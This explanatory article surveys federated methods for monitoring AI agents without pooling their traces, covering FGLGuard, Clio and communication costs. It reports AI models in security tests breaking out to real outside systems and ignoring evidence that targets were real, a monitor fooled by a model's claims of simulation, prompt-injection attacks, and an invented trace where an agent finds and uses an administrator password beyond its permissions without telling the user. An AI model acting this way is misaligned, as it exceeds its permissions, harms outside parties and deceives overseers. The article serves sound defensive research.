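# Federated learning and federated platforms for privacy-preserving monitoring of AI systems

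## Why data about AI behaviour is scattered, and what "federated" means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without copying the data into one place. Each party trains the model on its own machines and sends only the resulting changes to a central service, which combines them. Federated analytics applies the same approach to statistics. The parties compute on their own records, and an analyst receives only the combined figures. Google researchers developed both methods for mobile phones, where most deployed systems still run.

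Monitoring AI systems is a newer and much less settled use of federated methods. Companies increasingly give work to agents, which are AI systems that call tools and take actions rather than only answering questions. The records of what these agents do are the best evidence of how they go wrong. These records also contain customers' names, internal documents and passwords, so the organisations that hold them rarely want to share them and often aren't allowed to. Federated methods might let those organisations learn from one another's records without reading them.

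### What a monitor needs to see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the monitoring of deployed AI in three workshops in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), defines monitoring as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. Its six categories are functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For someone in charge of agents, the practical concerns are failed tasks, customers who misuse the system, behaviour that drifts after release, and unsafe actions such as deleting files nobody asked the agent to delete. Tests before release cannot settle these concerns because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and some models can detect an evaluation.

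The basic data for monitoring is the trace, which records the prompts, messages, tool calls, tool outputs and result of one agent run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of traces and describes logging tools that also capture timestamps, costs, the agent's stated reasoning and its permissions. Here is an invented trace from an accounting firm whose agent keeps a dental clinic's books.

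| Step | What the trace records | What is private in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt: find out why Rosa Lindqvist's March invoice is still open | The patient's name, and the fact that she is a patient |
| 2 | Permission: read-only access to the billing folder | The firm's access rules |
| 3 | Tool call: open the payments database. Output: access denied | The database's internal address |
| 4 | Tool call: search the shared drive for "password". Output: a settings file with an administrator's login | A working credential |
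| 5 | Tool call: log in to the payments database as administrator. Output: 212 payment records | The credential again, and the bank details of 212 people |
| 6 | Result: the patient's card expired on 2 March | One person's payment history |

The employee who asked gets a correct answer that gives no sign of steps 4 and 5, where the agent looked for a password and used rights that nobody had given it. A monitor that reads only final answers would score the run as a success. Deleting private details before sharing the trace can also remove evidence of the misbehaviour. The patient's name can be deleted without losing any, but the evidence is the sequence of a refusal, a search and a login with somebody else's credential, and a filter that blanks out every file name and tool argument would remove much of it.

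### Why nobody holds all the traces

When a model runs on a phone, its prompts and outputs stay there unless the software sends them somewhere. Operators, the organisations that run agents, hold most agent traces. The accounting firm has everything in the table above. The developer of the underlying model may see the text that passes through its service, but not necessarily what happened inside the firm's database. If the firm runs a downloadable model on its own servers, the developer sees nothing. According to a 2024 index of developers' transparency cited by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer tells them. The number of separate holders is likely to grow. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while only 21% reported a mature way of governing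 them.

Law and contracts then keep the traces where they are. According to work that Rao and colleagues quote, activity logs may contain personal data that the holder cannot legally share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers may rule out sharing altogether. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. The clinic's patients gave their bank details to pay for dental work, and it is at least doubtful that training another company's misbehaviour detector is compatible with that purpose.

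For some failures, a single operator's trace holds only part of the evidence. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures that arise between agents of different organisations and that no single organisation's controls can reach. If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent agree on a bad contract, each firm has a record of only its own side.

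### One failure in several companies' logs

Disclosures in 2026 illustrated this scattering. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in six of them. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic was able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

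The test environments came from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several AI laboratories. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI of a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI (2026) made this case public a few days later. Meta's case became public on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed the Gemini case to the same security issues and had notified the laboratories involved in late July.

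Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures by several of its customers to one test scenario, whose invented company name happened to match a real web domain. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Each laboratory therefore had at most a handful of odd runs in a very large log, and could not tell from that log that its competitors had them too.

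A shared monitor would not necessarily have caught the problem in spring. Irregular ran these tests for all the laboratories involved and was better placed than anyone to connect the cases, yet according to Anthropic, neither company knew of the open connection until Anthropic's July review. Access to everyone's traces is of little use without a working detector, and detection was difficult here because nearly everything a model does in a hacking exercise looks like an attack. Irregular reports that existing classifiers also flag most of the legitimate actions.

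Anthropic's follow-up in September found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The company had expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. It also tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, but two months later it described them as misaligned behaviour, with models disregarding evidence that their targets were real. Organisations that want to train a detector together need to agree on what counts as an incident, which is hard when even one organisation's view of its own incidents can change.

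These were also the easy cases legally, because the laboratories could freely read their own test transcripts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, notes that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all occurred in internal evaluations, not in customers' deployments. Even so, Irregular wants the parties to set up a carefully tailored framework before sharing any transcripts.

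### Pool, stay local or federate

The obvious remedy is to pool the data by copying all traces to one place and analysing them there. This is the best arrangement for the analyst, who can ask new questions as they arise, open a strange case and read it, or check a label by hand. However, every contributor must trust the holder of the pool, the legal obstacles apply in full, and a single break-in can expose all the data.

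Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is the best-documented attempt to pool conversations while protecting the people in them. Language models summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and describe each group, so analysts can see patterns without reading conversations. Four layers protect privacy: the model leaves private details out of the summaries, the system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, the model again omits private details when it describes a group, and a last model removes any description that still contains some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final groups. Clio also helped with safety by exposing a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern invisible in any single conversation. But Tamkin and colleagues concede that formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text, so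 the evidence for Clio's privacy comes from tests.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and in spring 2026 let Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR run their own studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic staff reviewed every group description before passing it on. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. They added their own conversations to the pool and got it to reveal the medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted, with almost no false answers. They needed to know only the person's age, gender and one symptom.

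The share of vulnerable chats fell as the pool grew, and Annamalai and colleagues themselves think an attack on the live service might take millions of inserted conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how feasible the attack was, and the auditors it had hired could not re-identify anyone. But they did not consider an outsider who plants conversations in order to read the published results. Clio's protections seem to have held so far in practice, though the margin is unknown.

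A plainer limitation for monitoring agents is that the published Clio results and the 2026 pilot both left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through its programming interface. Those are the customers most like the accounting firm. Even a company with millions of conversations on its own servers did not pool the ones from these customers for study.

Monitoring only locally avoids all of this because no data leaves the operator, but a single operator may have too few runs to recognise a rare failure. Suppose an operator's agents complete 10,000 runs a year and a certain failure occurs once in 23,500 runs, the rate in Anthropic's July review. That rate comes from hacking tests, so it is only an illustration. The operator would wait more than two years, on average, to see one case, and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. Twenty such operators together would see eight or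 nine cases a year.

Federating is meant to find those eight or nine cases without pooling the traces. The traces stay with the participants, the parties that compute on their own data and contribute the result. A coordinator sets the task, picks the participants and distributes the model or the query. Federating has drawbacks that are less visible than those of pooling. Every participant has to run the software and record its traces in a compatible form. When a figure looks odd, the analyst cannot open the trace behind it. The results participants send can still reveal some of their data, and the strongest protections against this add random noise, which interferes most with detecting the rare events a monitor is meant to find.

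### Three uses of the word

Federated learning in the strict sense produces a model. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced it in a 2017 paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A coordinator sends the current model to a selection of participants. Each participant trains it further on local data and returns the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator then averages these changes and starts the next round. For monitoring agents, the model could be a detector that reads a trace and scores how suspicious it is.

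Federated analytics produces numbers, such as how many runs last week contained a refusal followed by a login with a different credential. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, trace the idea to a 2020 publication by Daniel Ramage and Stefano Mazzocchi of Google. The system Cheu and colleagues present, which Google uses in production, is federated in a slightly looser sense, because phones upload their data in encrypted form and only approved programs on specially protected servers can open it.

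People also call a platform federated when approved queries are sent to the data. A researcher submits a question or a program, and each data holder decides whether to allow it. If it does, it runs the query on its own machines and releases the result. The rules on who may ask what matter here as much as the mathematics. Anthropic's 2026 pilot worked partly this way, with questions from outside and only checked summaries going back, but it had just one data holder, so it wasn't federated. The Australian report by Reid and colleagues uses "federated governance" differently, for organisations whose agents work in a shared environment under agreed rules, wherever the data may be.

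### Phones, organisations and adversaries

Most experience with these methods comes from the cross-device setting, where millions of phones each hold a little data and any of them may drop out when its battery runs low. Operators of agents would form a cross-silo federation, with perhaps five to fifty members that know each other's identities, stay online and each hold many traces. This is easier to engineer, but privacy is harder to protect with so few members. If two accounting firms add up their incidents, each can subtract its own count to find the other's, whereas a total over a million phones reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The information that needs protecting also differs, because a firm may want to hide its own incident rate as well as its clients' names.

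How much protection a federation needs depends on the adversary it must defend against. An "honest but curious" adversary follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. For example, a coordinator might run each round correctly and then try to work out from an update what was in the firm's traces. A malicious adversary breaks the rules, for example by sending a doctored model, submitting false results or inventing participants. Any party in the federation could be either kind. Cheu and colleagues design for malicious adversaries, assuming that the company running the service may try to "observe or even interfere with" the processing. The attackers in *CLIOPATRA* were malicious contributors who needed only to be able to add chats and read the published results.

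The difference matters because a defence against a curious coordinator can fail against a malicious one. For example, a rule might let the coordinator see only the sum of a hundred contributions. That is a sensible safeguard against a curious coordinator, but a malicious one can fill ninety-nine of the places with fake participants, subtract their contributions, and work out the accounting firm's.

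## Training a shared misbehaviour detector without pooling traces

Suppose for now that everyone in the federation is honest. The accounting firm and a few other operators want one detector that scores each trace between 0 and 1, with high scores for runs in which an agent probably misbehaved.

### Federated averaging

A detector of this kind is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained on traces already labelled safe or unsafe. A computer scores a small batch of traces and measures the loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. It then calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. Training repeats this thousands of times.

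The simplest way to spread training over several operators is to split every step. Each operator computes the gradient on all its own traces, and the coordinator averages the gradients, weighted by each operator's number of traces, and takes the step. This is exactly the step that training on all the pooled traces would have taken, but every step requires a full exchange of messages.

McMahan and colleagues, who introduced federated learning, let each participant take many steps before it reports back. In each round of their method, federated averaging, a participant starts from the coordinator's current parameters and goes through its own data once or several times. It then returns its new parameters, or just the changes, together with the number of examples it used. The coordinator weights each participant's result by that number. With k participants, the new shared parameters are

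w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

where w₁ to wₖ are the parameters that come back, n₁ to nₖ are the participants' numbers of examples, and n is the total.

In this invented round, the detector has only one parameter, the weight it gives to a login that follows a refusal. The coordinator sends out a starting weight of 0.50. The accounting firm runs three training steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients are −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, so the weight rises to 0.62, then 0.72, then 0.80. The firm sends only 0.80 back. Two other operators do the same with their own traces.

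| Operator | Traces | Share of all traces | Weight after local training | Change from 0.50 | Contribution to the average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 600 | 0.6 | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Travel agency | 300 | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Law office | 100 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| New shared detector | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

The next round starts from 0.67. A plain average of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 would have been 0.50, leaving the detector unchanged. Weighting by size makes every trace count equally, so the law office has little influence even if it has a good reason for its answer (perhaps its agents routinely switch accounts).

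The extra local steps greatly reduce communication. In one experiment by McMahan and colleagues, a network that recognises handwritten digits needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one step per round, but only 20 with five passes over the local data in batches of ten. The reduction was much smaller, from 483 rounds to 229, when most participants held examples of only two digits. The largest reduction, from 3,906 rounds to 41, was for a model trained on Shakespeare's text, with each participant holding the lines of one role.

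Averaging the parameters of neural networks works only under certain conditions. When McMahan and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and averaged them, the result was much worse than either network. When the two networks shared a starting point, the average did better on the full data than either one. Federated averaging therefore starts every participant from the same parameters in each round. Too much local training can also do harm. A model trained on Shakespeare stopped improving or got worse when participants made very many passes over their local data in each round.

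### How FGLGuard turns traces into a detector

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) presents FGLGuard, the most complete attempt to train a misbehaviour detector without pooling traces. FGLGuard monitors teams of agents that pass messages to one another. The researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, simulated all four operators on one computer.

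FGLGuard takes its basic representation from *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier detector for pooled data that treats a team of agents as a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's messages reach another. If the accounting firm gives its bookkeeping to a team of four agents, one to plan, one to search files, one to query databases and one to write the answer, the trace of a run becomes a graph of four nodes. A small off-the-shelf language model, which stays fixed, turns each message into a list of 384 numbers that roughly captures what the message is about. FGLGuard describes each agent by the average of the lists for its own messages over the last three rounds of discussion, and each arrow by a sequence of such lists.

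Next, the traces need labels. For 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks that can lead agents into unsafe behaviour, Yu and colleagues used the benchmark's own judge model. It labels a whole trace "safe" or "unsafe", and every agent in the team receives that label, even those that did nothing unsafe. Labelling only the agent that gave the final answer worked no better. In the two smaller collections, people labelled the 568 traces in R-Judge, while a program labels those in AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent, by checking whether the attacker's goal was met.

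The detector is a small neural network with about half a million parameters. For each agent, it combines the agent's own description with those of the agents that send it messages, using weights learned from the labels. It does this twice, then gives every agent a risk score. The trace's overall score is that of the agent that gave the final answer.

Training then follows federated averaging, except that each operator adds to the ordinary loss a penalty of 0.005 times the squared distance between its parameters and those the coordinator sent out. The penalty, an idea from a method called FedProx, discourages an operator with unusual traces from pulling its copy far from everyone else's. The four operators train for 40 rounds, with two passes per round.

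The detector gives each trace a score, so the operators must also agree on a threshold above which a trace is flagged. Each operator sets aside some labelled traces, runs the finished detector on them, and sends the coordinator the scores and labels. Like the updates, these may reveal something about the traces. The coordinator picks the threshold that catches as many unsafe traces as possible while flagging at most 10% of the safe ones, counted across all operators.

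This false-alarm budget suits the benchmarks, where 38% to 53% of the traces are unsafe, but it is far too high for most real monitoring. An operator with 10,000 runs a year would get about 1,000 false alarms, but at the failure rate from Anthropic's July review, it would see less than one real failure in two years. The budget is also guaranteed only for the traces used to set the threshold, and new kinds of work can produce more alarms.

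Before each action, the guard rebuilds the graph from the last three rounds and scores every agent. It takes the highest score among the acting agent and those that send it messages, and compares that score with the threshold, because the acting agent's text may look clean even when the problem started with an agent that messaged it. In the accounting team, the agent that writes the answer has done nothing suspicious, but the one that found the password has. If the score is too high, the acting agent gets one chance to rewrite its output, and a second high score leads to a refusal.

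Yu and colleagues had FGLGuard check only final answers, because checking tool calls as well on Agent-SafetyBench cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed from 72.5% to 66.4% and barely improved safety. At the dental clinic, the agent gives its answer only after it has opened the payment records, so this version of FGLGuard could withhold the answer and alert someone but could not prevent the intrusion.

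### Did federated training beat pooling?

Yu and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen unsafe trace higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained elsewhere | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 |
| Each operator trains alone | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
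| G-Safeguard, trained on the pooled traces | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

The top row shows the risk of the easiest alternative to federating, which is to download a finished detector. Yu and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on artificial attacks, following its original recipe. It was almost perfect on those attacks but did little better than guessing on Agent-SafetyBench. The same kind of network reached 0.695 after training on traces from that benchmark, so the network's design does not explain the poor result.

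Training together also beat training alone, by 0.06 to 0.13. Each simulated operator had only a quarter of the traces, which for AgentDojo meant 48. This is the gain that matters for recruiting participants. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Agent Optimization*, a theoretical framework for agents that learn across organisations, that a rational participant joins only if it does at least as well with the federation as without it, so a better average is not enough. Yu and colleagues report averages over the four operators. Since they divided the traces at random, each operator had much the same mixture and probably gained about as much as the others. Real operators' traces differ, and results were less even when Yu and colleagues tested skewed and mixed data.

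The more surprising claim is that FGLGuard beats pooled training on all three benchmarks. There are good reasons to doubt the comparison, including that pooled training has access to everything federated training has.

The pooled detector is G-Safeguard, not FGLGuard trained on pooled data. According to Yu and colleagues, it shares FGLGuard's attention layers but describes agents differently. They write that G-Safeguard derives an agent's description from the messages it receives, so an agent that receives none has no description, and that describing agents by their own messages is their improvement. In the Agent-SafetyBench runs, only about a fifth of the possible arrows between agents existed. If these were independent, the agent giving the final answer would receive no messages in about half of the runs. The difference in how agents are described could easily change AUROC by a few hundredths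 there, wherever the training took place.

It is also unclear whether the baseline used text features to describe agents. In the G-Safeguard paper, Wang and colleagues define an agent's description by its past messages, much as FGLGuard does, but their account of the experiments mentions text features only for the arrows. Either way, training FGLGuard's own network on each benchmark's pooled traces would settle the matter, and the main comparison doesn't include that experiment. The closest test used mixed traces from four sources, where federated and pooled training came within 0.03 of each other and pooling was ahead on AgentDojo.

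Plain federated averaging ran on FGLGuard's network without the penalty, so comparing the two shows what the penalty adds. Plain averaging beat the pooled baseline by 0.010 on Agent-SafetyBench and 0.040 on R-Judge, but lost to it by 0.023 on AgentDojo. FGLGuard therefore needs the penalty to beat the pooled baseline on all three benchmarks. The penalty's gain of 0.02 to 0.05 is hard to explain, because it is meant to help when operators' data differ, and here the data did not differ. Elsewhere in the paper, FGLGuard scores 0.704 on Agent-SafetyBench in a single run with the same team size and random wiring, which is level with plain averaging.

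The test sets are also small, with 400 traces for Agent-SafetyBench, 113 for R-Judge and 47 for AgentDojo. By the usual formula, the standard errors of the pooled baseline's scores are about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08. The error of the difference between two detectors is likely to be smaller, since both score the same traces. AgentDojo's test set has 18 unsafe traces and 29 safe ones, which can be paired in 522 ways. FGLGuard's lead of 0.004 on AgentDojo amounts to ranking two more of those pairs correctly. Its lead on R-Judge is large enough to take seriously.

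Federated training might do better than pooling because averaging may reduce overfitting. McMahan and colleagues found that their averaged networks were slightly more accurate than networks trained one step per round, and conjectured that this was the reason. A network with half a million parameters and 455 training traces, as for R-Judge, is at risk of overfitting. But pooled training can use other remedies for overfitting, so this would be a reason to improve pooled training rather than evidence of a lasting advantage for federation. It is safer to conclude that federated training loses little or no accuracy when the operators are similar.

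The labels are another limitation. Yu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5, judge samples of 100 guarded traces. Its agreement with the first judge was between 0.38 and 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC on Agent-SafetyBench therefore partly measures how well the detector imitates one judge. If four companies train on the same judge's labels, federated training spreads that judge's mistakes to all of them.

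### Does the detector need the graph?

Work on pooled traces suggests that a much simpler detector might do as well. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on sessions in which attackers had altered the arguments or outputs of an agent's tool calls. The best graph network reached an AUROC of 0.917. Logistic regression matched it using averaged and maximum text features and no graph, and ensembles of decision trees reached 0.975. Federated averaging suits logistic regression well because the parameters of the operators' models correspond one to one. Decision trees lack this correspondence, so the operators would need a different procedure.

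The comparison uses single agents' sessions, and graphs may be more useful for teams. In another of Zavrak's results, which applies to both, a detector that saw only which tools the agent called and how long the responses were, not the text, scored 0.640. At least for attacks of this sort, most of the signal is in the private text, so operators can't avoid the privacy problem by removing it and pooling the rest.

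Zavrak also found that the usual way of dividing data can inflate a detector's score. If traces of the same task appear in both the training and the test data, the detector can learn to recognise the task. This overlap raised the AUROC of the detector without text from 0.640 to 0.898. Yu and colleagues avoided this on Agent-SafetyBench by never splitting a task's traces between the training and test data.

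### Blocking live attacks

FGLGuard's live test used AgentDojo, where agents do ordinary office tasks and some of the material they read contains instructions planted by an attacker, an attack called prompt injection. For instance, a document might contain an instruction for the accounting firm's agent to send the clinic's bank details to an outside address. The attackers achieved their goal in 40.1% of attempts without a guard and 23.0% with FGLGuard, a relative reduction of 43%. The 95% confidence intervals, 33% to 46% and 18% to 28%, do not overlap.

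The guard almost certainly works, but nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The test also covered only one type of attack, by attackers who had not adapted to the guard. When there was no attack, the share of normal tasks completed rose from 57.5% to 65.0%. This is unexpected, because a guard can only block or rewrite what an agent produces. Some of the rise is probably noise, since all the live figures come from a single random seed.

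The pooled guard let through 26.2% of attacks, within FGLGuard's interval, but completed fewer normal tasks than FGLGuard, at 50.0%. The guards that operators trained alone let through 31.7% on average (range 15.9% to 39.8%). The best of these let through fewer attacks than FGLGuard, but a guard can do that by blocking nearly everything. Yu and colleagues report that some local guards fired indiscriminately, while others had thresholds so high that they hardly fired. An operator with few traces has trouble both training a detector and choosing its threshold.

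### A test that was too easy

In an earlier study, *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, Jayathilaka (2025) trained a detector for malicious prompts on 407 prompts divided among three simulated participants and tested it on another 102. The same small language model that FGLGuard uses turned each prompt into 384 numbers, and each participant trained a logistic regression on them. After ten rounds of averaging, the federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, as did the pooled detector, so the comparison reveals little about how the two training methods differ.

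Two perfect scores don't show which method is better, or whether federated training reduces accuracy on prompts that are hard to classify. Even for prompts of the same kind, 102 correct answers out of 102 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The study also doesn't report how well a participant would have done alone, and with prompts this easy to separate, a single participant might have scored 100% as well.

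Jayathilaka deliberately gave the participants different mixtures of harmless and malicious prompts, which should make averaging harder. About 90% of the first participant's prompts were harmless, and about 90% of the third's were malicious. The paper describes the second participant's prompts as evenly mixed in one place and 90% malicious in another. Jayathilaka acknowledges that the data were small and controlled and calls the result a proof of concept. The result shows that the software runs and that averaging didn't ruin the detector. FGLGuard's benchmarks, where every method makes many mistakes, are much more informative.

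### What a federation has to send

Yang and colleagues define the communication cost of a federation as the total size of everything that participants upload and download over all rounds. FGLGuard's half a million parameters, at four bytes each, take up 2 MB. Each operator downloads 2 MB and uploads 2 MB in each of 40 rounds, for a total of 160 MB. The coordinator handles 640 MB for the four operators together.

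This is less data than the traces themselves only if there are enough of them. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and published the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 115,000 per run. At roughly four bytes per token, a run takes up 460 KB and the whole collection 10 GB. FGLGuard's 160 MB would then equal about 350 runs. An operator with 10,000 runs a year would have 4.6 GB of raw traces, nearly thirty times as much as it exchanges in training.

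Such figures probably overstate the text in a trace, because an agent typically rereads the whole conversation at every turn and the count includes each rereading. *Memphis* (2026), a case study of one long agent task, reports an extreme example in which one model read 77 to 109 million tokens per trial, nearly all of them repeats, and wrote between 109,000 and 623,000. In FGLGuard's experiment, each operator had 400 Agent-SafetyBench traces of at most 16 short messages, plus tool outputs, and could probably have sent them all in less than 160 MB. Organisations federate to keep traces on their own systems, and seldom to save bandwidth.

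A detector this small also needs little computing power. A complete training run took a few minutes on one workstation without a graphics processor, and a live check takes about 50 milliseconds. Labelling needs more, because a judge model has to read every training trace. Yu and colleagues ran their judge on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. Each operator would need something similar or would have to send its traces to an outside judge, which federated training is meant to avoid.

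### Larger detectors and low-rank adapters

A federation might prefer to fine-tune a language model as its detector, which could follow a long argument or recognise an unfamiliar tool. But a model with 13 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 26 GB, and sending it in both directions for forty rounds would transfer about 2 TB per operator.

The usual remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The operators leave the model's large parameter matrices unchanged and train a correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the operators send only these two. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full correction would have 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries, 128 times fewer.

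Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, measured transfers of 9.0 MB per participant in each direction for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a rank of 32, *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) calculates about 52 MB if the adapters cover two kinds of table in each layer and 250 MB if they cover all the main ones. The totals below assume FGLGuard's 40 rounds, although larger models may need more or fewer.

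| What each operator trains | Size in each direction | Total for 40 rounds, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 1,536 text features | 6 kB | 0.5 MB |
| FGLGuard's network | 2 MB | 160 MB |
| Adapters for a 1.1-billion-parameter model | 9 MB | 0.7 GB |
| Adapters for a 13-billion-parameter model, two kinds of table | 52 MB | 4.2 GB |
| Adapters for the same model, all main tables | 250 MB | 20 GB |
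| All parameters of the same model | 26 GB | 2.1 TB |

Adapters complicate the averaging. Each operator's correction is B times A, but multiplying the average B by the average A does not generally give the average correction. Suppose each table has a single entry. One operator arrives at B = 1 and A = 3, and the other arrives at B = 3 and A = 1, so both corrections are 3. The coordinator averages the Bs to 2 and the As to 2, and everyone receives a correction of 4. The error grows as the operators' data become less alike.

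One solution is to fix A at the start and train only B, which makes averaging exact and, in Franklin's measurements, cuts each message from 9.0 MB to 3.2 MB. The model learns somewhat less well with half of the adapter frozen, so Franklin trained both tables at first and froze A once progress slowed. This cut traffic by 40.5% compared with a method that always sends both tables, with a very small loss of quality. In *FedSRD*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) have the coordinator multiply each participant's B and A before averaging, and only the entries that affect the result most are sent. They report 90% less traffic with no loss of accuracy. All of these are simulations on general question-answering, coding or mathematics data, and none trained a misbehaviour detector.

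Participants can also share written answers to a set of prompts instead of parameters, as *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* proposes. With ten participants and 1,024 prompts, this takes about 5 MB per round in total. Written answers are easier to read than parameters, though, so operators would have to check them for private details.

Operators who do want to train a whole large model can exchange updates less often. DiLoCo, a method for training language models across distant data centres, descends from federated averaging. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), it cuts the number of exchanges roughly in proportion to the number of local steps, but somewhat lowers the quality of the average. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that on connections of 50 megabits per second or less, training is practical only if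 operators take 50 to 500 local steps between exchanges and also compress messages at least 64-fold.

Most organisations have no such problem with adapters. The 250 MB message takes 40 seconds even at 50 megabits per second, and the local training takes much longer. Franklin's first 34 experiments used models of one and three billion parameters, with ten simulated participants each. They took about 285 hours on Apple computers, or more than eight hours per experiment, compared with a few minutes for FGLGuard.

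## When operators' data differ

In the main tests by Yu and colleagues, the operators had similar mixtures of traces, but real operators would differ more. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Kale (2026) points out that organisations with agents differ in industry, workload, tools, languages and users. Researchers call such differences heterogeneity, or describe the data as non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). At least six kinds of difference matter for a shared misbehaviour detector.

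| What differs | Invented example | Effect on a shared detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Planted instructions reach the travel agency by email and the law office in scanned contracts | Each operator's traces cover only some of the attacks |
| Tools | Repeated logins are normal with one payment tool and suspicious with another | The same action has different meanings |
| Languages | The law office's agents write in Finnish | The same misbehaviour produces different text features |
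| Underlying models | One operator's agents explain every step, another's write a few words | As above |
| Rate of unsafe behaviour | One run in 5 at one operator, one in 1,000 at another | Local training at the second favours scoring everything as safe |
| Labelling standards | The accounting firm labels any switch of accounts unsafe, the law office allows it | The labels contradict each other |

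Contradictory labels are the hardest to deal with. A flexible enough detector could learn to recognise many attacks in many languages, but if two operators label the same behaviour differently, a detector that reads only the trace must be wrong for one of them. FGLGuard's benchmarks have this problem too, because their labels come from a judge model, human readers and a program, each with a different definition of "unsafe".

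### Why averaging goes wrong

The many local steps of federated averaging lead each operator towards whatever suits its own traces. Two operators and a detector with one parameter, w, are enough to show the harm. The first operator's loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. The second's is (9/2)(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and has nine times the curvature. The gradients are w and 9(w − 1), and the combined loss is lowest where they cancel:

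w + 9(w − 1) = 0, so w = 0.9

Suppose the coordinator weights both operators equally and each takes one step of size 0.1 per round. The first returns 0.9w. The second returns w − 0.9(w − 1), or 0.1w + 0.9. The average is 0.5w + 0.45. Training settles where a round leaves w unchanged, at w = 0.9, which is the right answer.

With ten steps per round, the first operator reduces w by 10% at each step and returns 0.349w. The second moves w nine-tenths of the remaining distance to 1 at each step, so it returns almost exactly 1. The average is now (0.349w + 1)/2, and w settles at 1/1.651, or about 0.61, where more rounds don't improve it. The combined loss there is 0.88, nearly twice the 0.45 at the optimum.

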